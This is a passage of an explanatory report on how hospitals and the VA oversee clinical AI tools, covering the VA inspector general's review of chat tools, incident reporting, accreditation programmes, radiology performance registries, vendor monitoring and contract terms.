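A doctor might get almost the same note by letting the scribe listen to a visit as by pasting a transcript of it into VA GPT, but only the scribe would come with the testing and monitoring required for high-impact AI. According to Oliverio, VA classed even the public chatbot on its website, which helps veterans find information and complete tasks, as high-impact.

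VA has a reasonable argument for not designating its chat tools high-impact. Most uses of a general chat tool, such as tidying an email, have no effect on anyone's health, and applying seven requirements to each one would be excessive. In clinical work, a draft note is not itself a decision. After the January memorandum, a VA official said that staff always make the decisions about patient care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*.

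That argument would also apply to the scribe, because clinicians make the decisions when they use it too. VA could have avoided the inconsistency by classifying uses separately, so that writing patients' notes in VA GPT was high-impact and tidying emails was not. The inventory has a category for uses that VA presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. VA put nothing in it, so the inventory contains no formal explanation for leaving out the clinical use of the chat tools.

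### The comparison with search engines

VA's AI leaders told the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The OIG calls the comparison flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, whereas a chat tool combines and transforms its sources into new text.

The comparison is more convincing for general questions than for notes. A doctor who looks up a drug's side effects can check the answer elsewhere in either case. But to check an AI summary of a long hospital stay for omissions, the doctor has to go back through the record, which the summary was meant to avoid. Even for general questions, the comparison was weak at the time of the review because neither tool could search the web and their knowledge was out of date. VHA has since reported that Copilot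 Chat can search the web.

The leaders' emphasis on users also reflected federal policy. One AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level" and minimise unnecessary bureaucracy. OMB tells agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation and to let people at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risks. However, these people must be trained and accountable officials, not just any user, and OMB also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

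Individual users, however careful, cannot provide all the oversight needed. A doctor can correct a mistake in one note but has no way of knowing that the same prompt has produced the same mistake at other hospitals.

### An incident that nobody could trace

Suppose a VA doctor uses a colleague's prompt to write a discharge summary in VA GPT. The hospital has stopped the patient's blood thinner, but the summary leaves this out. The doctor doesn't notice and copies the summary into the record. Another doctor relies on it and renews the prescription, and the patient has a serious bleed.

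A nurse reports the bleed through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the Department of Defense. At the time of the review, the system's list of causes did not include AI, so the patient safety manager might reasonably record a medication error. The safety centre's AI lead confirmed that a manager may choose a category based on what happened to the patient and miss AI's role.

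The note itself would not help, because VA had no way to identify records written with AI. An investigator would probably conclude that the first doctor forgot to mention the blood thinner. If that doctor remembered using VA GPT, the investigator could look at the prompt but could not search for other notes written with it. Colleagues might keep using the prompt for months.

VA needed a way to report AI's involvement in an incident, like Duke's AI flag. It also needed a label on AI-written notes so that staff would know when to report that involvement. With labels, VA could also look for patterns, such as one version of a tool that repeatedly leaves out medication changes.

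Text from a chat tool is harder to label than text from a scribe built into the records system, because the scribe's text can be labelled automatically. When a clinician copies text from a chat window, the records system may not be able to identify its source. VA could ask clinicians to tick a box, but busy clinicians will forget. A button that sends text from the chat tool to the record, with the tool, version and prompt attached, would probably work better. VA would still have to decide how to handle a draft that the clinician has mostly rewritten.

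In 2025 the safety centre asked the Defense Health Agency, the military agency that shares its reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. A hospital with its own reporting system could have made this change much more easily.

### No mentions of AI in the incident reports

The inspectors searched the reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. As with Duke's flag, this may mean only that staff did not recognise when AI had contributed to an event.

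If AI contributed to one in every 10,000 reported incidents, or 18 a year, and each reporter had a one in ten chance of mentioning it, the chance that none of the 18 reports mentioned AI would be about 15%. If each reporter had only a one in fifty chance of mentioning it, that figure would rise to about 70%.

The result is more striking because the search was not limited to chat tools. MeriTalk reports that VA had deployed or was piloting 107 AI uses in health and medicine. It would be surprising if none had contributed to even a near miss. But VA OIG does not give its search terms, so it may have missed reports that named a product without calling it AI.

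The inspectors did not identify any patient injured by the chat tools or any dangerous note, but they found that VA could not have detected a pattern of harm if there had been one. They also did not weigh the tools' possible benefits. VA's users estimated that the tools saved them two to three hours a week on average. Some of that time may have gone to patients, although not all the users were clinicians.

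### Three recommendations, due in April 2027

VA OIG made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs VHA:

| Recommendation | VHA's answer | What VHA plans |
|---|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses of chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle | Guidance on testing, monitoring, training and transparency, with penalties for inappropriate use |
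| Evaluate whether to adapt the scribe's safeguards for chat tools | Agreed | Guidance on quality checks before and during clinical use, with an updated list of tools |
| Include AI risks in patient safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed | Changes to the reporting system and new educational materials |

All three recommendations have a target date of April 2027. VHA does not explain why it agreed to the first only in principle. The second is fairly mild, because VA could evaluate the scribe's safeguards and decide not to adapt them.

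The planned penalties for misusing VA GPT could undermine the plan for reporting, because they would give doctors a reason not to mention it when something goes wrong. VA OIG cites guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI that includes voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events, which would reduce this problem.

Some changes began before the June report. In January, VHA's IT committee announced a working group on AI in health care, chaired jointly by the National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team. This gave the previously informal partnership a formal structure, and it now reports through the committee to the under secretary. After the January memorandum, VA's AI leaders also added the safety centre to a separate subcommittee that assesses AI. The centre has since supplied safety information for the launch of new AI products, and plans to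 work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category in the next update of the reporting system.

There are fewer signs of progress since June. A July 2026 copy of the web page for VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* lists all three recommendations as open, which is unsurprising so long before the target date. VA does not appear to have announced the finished guidance since then.

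The people responsible have changed. Worthington announced in March that he was leaving, according to MeriTalk. John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed VHA's response, resigned in July, and FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work* reported that John Figueroa had taken over as acting head. In an email to staff, Figueroa listed continued adoption of technologies such as the scribe among VHA's priorities. The plan depends on two small teams and a busy under secretary, so it could easily slip when the leaders change, although the working group makes it more likely to survive.

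VA is still adding AI tools. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported in September that the department was seeking a contract to expand the scribe's use. Kimberly McManus, the acting chief AI officer, said that VA would soon introduce more AI tools and that there was also a "risk of not deploying technology" (GovCIO, *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*). McManus is right that delay has risks, but clinicians may be using the new tools for months before VA's rules on clinical use are ready.

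## Oversight by accreditors, shared registries and vendors

Hospitals can hand part of their AI oversight to outside organisations. Accreditors inspect how a hospital oversees its AI, shared registries compare its results with those of other hospitals, and vendors monitor the products they sell. Outside help may matter most to small hospitals that can't staff a monitoring team.

### The Joint Commission's seven elements

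The guidance on incident reports that VA's inspectors cited comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and CHAI, whose members include health systems. CHAI (2025) announced it on 17 September 2025. Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

1. AI policies and a governance structure
2. Patient privacy and transparency
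3. Data security and limits on how others use the data
4. Ongoing quality monitoring
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events
6. Assessment of risk and bias
7. Education and training

The two organisations want hospitals to have a formal governance structure and at least one designated person with technical expertise to lead the use of AI. They also want the hospital's board to receive regular updates on uses, outcomes and possible adverse events. This does not require a separate AI team, so a small hospital could give the work to its quality committee. The designated person resembles a governance operator, but the guidance does not require the job to be full-time or give that person the power to stop a tool.

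How often a hospital should check a tool depends on how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI give no intervals or limits, but they advise frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and periodic checks for tools that help with administration or documentation. That is a poor rule for note-writing tools, because a summary that omits the fact that a blood thinner was stopped can hurt a patient as badly as a missed alert.

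In blinded reporting, a hospital shares an event without identifying itself or the patient. Staff first record the event in the hospital's incident system. The hospital then sends de-identified details to an independent body, such as a federally listed Patient Safety Organization, which looks for patterns and warns others. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported in August that ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, had opened its network to such reports.

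If a fault causes one recognised near miss a year at each of fifty hospitals, each hospital sees an isolated incident, while a shared body that collects their reports receives about one a week. This works only if someone at each hospital notices that AI was involved, which is also the weak point at Duke and VA.

The law firm Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the guidance as voluntary. But hospitals must follow some of the laws behind it, including HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which applies whenever they use patients' information in an AI tool, even one that a vendor runs.

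### A certificate for the hospital, not the tool

In May 2026 CHAI published playbooks that turn the guidance into more practical advice, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency with training. Blinded event reporting is no longer a separate area, though assessors may cover it under monitoring.

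Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* states that the programme does not validate individual products. A hospital's certification therefore would not mean that the Joint Commission had approved the invented sepsis alert, and the hospital would still answer to the patient and to its regulators if the alert failed.

Hackensack Meridian Health, an 18-hospital system in New Jersey, was the first to earn the certificate. According to Healthcare Dive, the process took three weeks, but the system had been using its governance framework for four years. Joel Klein, its chief digital and information officer, describes the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used a "tracer", a method from ordinary hospital surveys, which meant picking one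 tool from the AI inventory and asking for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the evaluation data and the risk assessment. The assessor then asked users whether they followed the tool slavishly, or even knew it existed.

Those interviews are the best part of the method, because a hospital can have excellent documents that its nurses don't know about. Healthcare Dive cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which only 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance.

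An assessor who starts a tracer from the inventory can't select a tool that is missing from it. Asking ward staff which AI tools they use, then checking their answers against the inventory, would help find missing tools. The tracer may also miss problems with tools that are on the list. If a hospital has forty registered tools and nobody monitors two of them, an assessor who picks one at random has a 5% chance of choosing an unmonitored tool, and one who picks five has a 24% chance of choosing at least one.

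Three weeks is also too short to observe drift. The certificate is evidence that a hospital has a way to notice faults, and would be much stronger evidence if assessors asked to see one that staff had found and repaired. The Joint Commission charges a fee based on an organisation's type and size, which gives it a reason to keep applicants happy, although a certificate that everyone obtained would soon be worth little.

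### URAC's accreditation

URAC, another accreditor, launched its AI programme two days before the Joint Commission's guidance appeared. The programme accredits both companies that develop AI and organisations that use it. Raths names the first three organisations to be accredited in *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation*: Guidehealth, which helps health plans and health systems manage patients' care; RediMinds, a technology and consulting firm; and SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy. None is a hospital, so we can learn little from these first accreditations about oversight on a ward.

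Shawn Griffin, URAC's chief executive, said in Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* that assessors look at how an organisation vets, rates and monitors its tools, and don't expect it to have 27 full-time staff. "Tell us what your plan is," Griffin said. Asking for a plan is fair to small organisations, but safety officers in England already have plenty of plans and lack the time to carry them out.

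Griffin also argues that an accreditor can change its standards faster than a regulator can change its rules. That helps with software that changes every few weeks. The standards come partly from the industry, though. URAC (2025) convened a committee of 29 experts to develop the programme, and Raths reports that they included people from Pfizer and Aidoc, which sells imaging AI. Vendors know the technology well, but they also benefit from standards they can easily meet.

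*Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026), the available account of the URAC accreditation process, comes from an organisation that went through it. It presents accreditation as a way to ensure trustworthy governance, and the organisation benefits if readers believe that. URAC does not appear to have published any comparison of faults or incidents before and after accreditation. As with the Joint Commission's certificate, an organisation is still responsible for using a faulty tool, and a developer is still responsible for its product.

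### How the radiology registry collects results

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional body, is planning its own accreditation programme. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and assess local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. The programme builds on a practice parameter, a set of professional recommendations that ACR approved earlier in 2026. The ICE Community's steps for facilities include defining "stop rules", which the Joint Commission's guidance lacks.

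ACR can also offer something that the other accreditors don't have, which is figures on how tools perform. Its data registry, Assess-AI, compares the results of AI tools with what radiologists wrote about the same scans. It works like this:

1. An AI tool analyses a scan, and a radiologist writes the report as usual.
2. Software at the hospital collects the AI result, the text of the report and technical details of the scan. It replaces patients' and doctors' identifiers with codes that only the hospital can trace back, as ACR explains.
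3. ACR uses commercial language models to extract the findings from the report. ACR calls the result a "surrogate ground truth", because it stands in for a confirmed diagnosis.
4. ACR calculates how often the AI result and the report agree, which it calls concordance.
5. The hospital receives dashboards for each tool. According to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, ACR updates the concordance figures monthly.

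A hospital can compare its figures with a national benchmark and, as ACR's *Assess-AI* describes, with facilities of a similar type, region and trauma level. Its own staff can then review the cases where the tool and the radiologist disagreed.

ACR (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including detecting brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks. AI that drafts whole radiology reports is harder to score, and in July ACR was still working on a method for it. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, points out that hospitals that already send ACR data on radiation doses or mammograms can reuse the same connections, so joining may be fairly easy for them.

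### What pooled results reveal and what they hide

Suppose a tool finds 90% of brain bleeds until a software update cuts that to 80%. At a hospital with ten bleeds a month, missed bleeds would rise on average from one to two a month, which could easily be due to chance. Across a hundred such hospitals, they would rise from about 100 to about 200 a month, which is too large an increase to be due to chance.

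Pooling data also helps to locate a fault. If concordance falls at only one hospital, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanning protocol. If it falls everywhere that uses version 4 of the software, the vendor has a problem. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*, a systematic review, summarises a 2021 guideline by Allen and colleagues, which similarly notes that recording which equipment and protocols were used can tie a decline to particular machines or manufacturers.

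However, agreement with radiologists is an imperfect measure of accuracy, especially if the radiologist sees the AI result before writing the report. Suppose 100 patients have brain bleeds and the tool finds 90. At first, radiologists check carefully and find eight of the other ten, so their reports record 98 bleeds. The tool's apparent sensitivity is 90 out of 98, or 92%. A year later, among another 100 such patients, the tool again finds 90, but radiologists trust it more and find only four of the other ten. The reports now record 94 bleeds, and apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, even though the number of missed bleeds has tripled from two to six.

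A hospital could detect this by asking a second radiologist to read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI result or the first report. Radiologists' time is expensive, and the sample would have to be large to include many missed bleeds.

Monthly figures are also slow, with an average wait of about two weeks. The language models that extract the findings can make mistakes, and a benchmark built from voluntary participants may not represent hospitals that take less interest in monitoring. If an update makes the tool worse everywhere, a hospital's figure could still match the national average, and the decline would show only in a comparison with last year's figure.

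The registry covers only imaging, so it doesn't help with the hypothetical sepsis alert. In radiology, ACR supplies the comparison, but the hospital has to act on it. When a tool misses a bleed, the hospital and the radiologist who signed the report remain answerable to the patient. The manufacturer is answerable to the FDA for its device, while ACR, which only measures the tool's performance, has neither duty.

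### Checking a closed model scan by scan

Stanford researchers have developed a way to monitor a radiology AI tool without waiting for the radiologist's report, called an ensemble monitoring model and described in a May 2026 Stanford HAI brief. It needs only the tool's answer, whereas most methods for estimating how much to trust an AI result need access to the model's internals or training data, which vendors rarely provide.

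In their study, the researchers trained five smaller models, each with a different design, to find brain bleeds, as the commercial tool does. All five run on every scan the tool analyses, and the software counts how many match the tool's result. If all five match, the radiologist has more reason to trust the result. If only one matches, the radiologist may want to look again or ask a colleague.

The team tested the method on nearly 3,000 scans. When the tool reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy whether bleeds were common or rare, and the benefit substantially outweighed the false alarms. When the tool reported no bleed, warnings gave modest gains where bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the gains where bleeds were rare.

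To see why, suppose the tool misses one bleed in ten, and the warning catches half of those misses but also goes off for 5% of patients without a bleed. If 300 of every 1,000 patients have bleeds, the warning catches 15 missed bleeds and raises 35 false alarms. If only 10 of every 1,000 do, it catches one missed bleed and raises about 100 false alarms for every 2,000 patients. An emergency department and an outpatient clinic might therefore need different thresholds, or the clinic might use warnings only for positive results.

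The Stanford HAI brief gives no figures for the size of the gains, and the people who wrote it also developed the method. They report that its mistakes tend to involve very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding, which radiologists also find difficult. It performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups. It also needs a new set of labelled scans for each task, although improvement began to level off after about a quarter of the training data.

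A fault that affects all six models could also go unnoticed. If a new scanner produces blurred images, the tool and its five monitors may all miss the same bleed, so their outputs would still agree. The hospital would still be accountable for the missed bleed.

### When the vendor does the monitoring

Vendors are well placed to notice some faults first because they know when they have changed a model and can see how it behaves at every customer's site. In the sepsis example, a vendor that counted missing lactate values across all its hospitals could spot the problem at one of them within a day, perhaps before anyone there had complained. It would also know how to repair the software.

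*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, cites American and European requirements that manufacturers monitor medical devices after sale. For tools that aren't medical devices, a hospital may have only its contract with the vendor to rely on.

The vendor has a financial interest in good results, and it can choose what to measure, so it needn't falsify anything. Suppose the sepsis alert starts with a sensitivity of 80%, and the vendor promises a warning if an update lowers it by more than five percentage points. Four updates then lower it by four points each. If the vendor compares each version only with the previous one, it never issues a warning, although sensitivity has dropped to 64%. A hospital that compared each version with the original 80% would have raised the alarm after the second update.

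Vendors have reasons to be honest too, since a hidden fault can lose them customers and lead to lawsuits. Sharing results among customers may strengthen those reasons, because a group that compares results is harder to reassure than a single customer. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reported in August that twelve American health systems had formed a group with Aidoc to build evidence on diagnostic AI and share lessons about governance. A good test of the group's independence will be whether it publishes a result unfavourable to Aidoc.

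A hospital keeps its duty to the patient even when a vendor monitors the tool, because the hospital chose the tool and continues to use it, and the vendor can't see whether a nurse received the alert. The manufacturer of a regulated device is accountable to the FDA for the product, while the hospital is accountable to its own regulators for the care it gives. A court may divide legal liability differently.

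### What the contract should cover

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to discuss, before buying a tool, who will monitor it. They also want clear channels for the vendor to announce updates and for the hospital to report faults. They say contracts should state the permitted uses of data, keep data exports to a minimum, forbid attempts to re-identify patients, and let the hospital audit the vendor and penalise breaches.

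The table turns this advice into terms for the sepsis alert. The terms on updates and faults go further than the guidance.

| Subject | What the vendor agrees to | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Give notice of each new version, time to test it and a way back to the old one | Local validation covers only the version that staff tested |
| Faults | Tell every affected customer within a fixed number of days, whoever found the fault | Another hospital may discover the lactate problem first |
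| Monitoring | Compare results with a fixed baseline and hand over the underlying figures | Staff can check the vendor's summary |
| Data | Use patients' data only for stated purposes and let the hospital keep and share its own performance results | The hospital can join a registry or warn others |
| Audit | Allow inspections and accept penalties for breaches | The other promises are hard to enforce without this |

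A hospital also needs to keep its performance records when it changes vendor, or it will lose the tool's history. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) treats the end of a product's life as a separate phase, after contract negotiation, monitoring and incident response.

If a tool changes every week, a hospital could ask the vendor for full notice of updates that affect the output and a monthly list of the rest. The vendor would then decide which updates need full notice, so the hospital should still occasionally rerun a few of its own test cases.

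### Hospitals without a monitoring team

Most AI governance advice depends on specialist staff that small hospitals don't have. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found that existing frameworks tended to suit large academic health systems with experts in data science, statistics and implementation. It proposes five levels of readiness, from ad hoc arrangements to leading practice, so that a hospital can choose a target that fits its resources.

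Community clinics face similar problems. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, lists limited IT, stretched compliance teams, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors. It recommends CHAI's free worksheets and checklists. These save a manager from writing a policy from scratch, but they don't give a clinic the bargaining power to obtain the contract terms described above.

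Accreditors might help small hospitals and clinics negotiate with vendors. If accreditors required a fixed baseline and notice of updates, hundreds of customers would ask a vendor for the same things, and the vendor would find it harder to refuse the smallest. The Joint Commission says its certification should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). But a clinic with little money might do better to spend the fee on a few hours of someone's time each month.

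ACR's tools could be better value for a small radiology department. ACR describes its own registry as cost-effective, and pooling data does help most where numbers are small. ACR also has an online calculator that predicts how a commercial tool will perform given how common a disease is among a hospital's own patients, which can prevent a bad purchase. For example, if a tool has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 67% of the patients it flags will have the disease when one in ten patients has it, but only 15% when one in a hundred does.

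Even with help from accreditors, registries and vendors, someone at the hospital has to read the reports and be able to stop a tool. If a hospital had ten tools and each tool's monthly report took twenty minutes to read, the reading would take 40 hours a year, which a quality manager could probably fit in. Investigating problems would take longer, but the vendor or the registry could do some of that work.

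The same manager would need to hear about local changes that outsiders can't see, such as a new laboratory code or a phone that nobody carries at night. If a hospital can't spare anyone to do this for a tool as consequential as a sepsis alert, it may be safer not to buy the tool.
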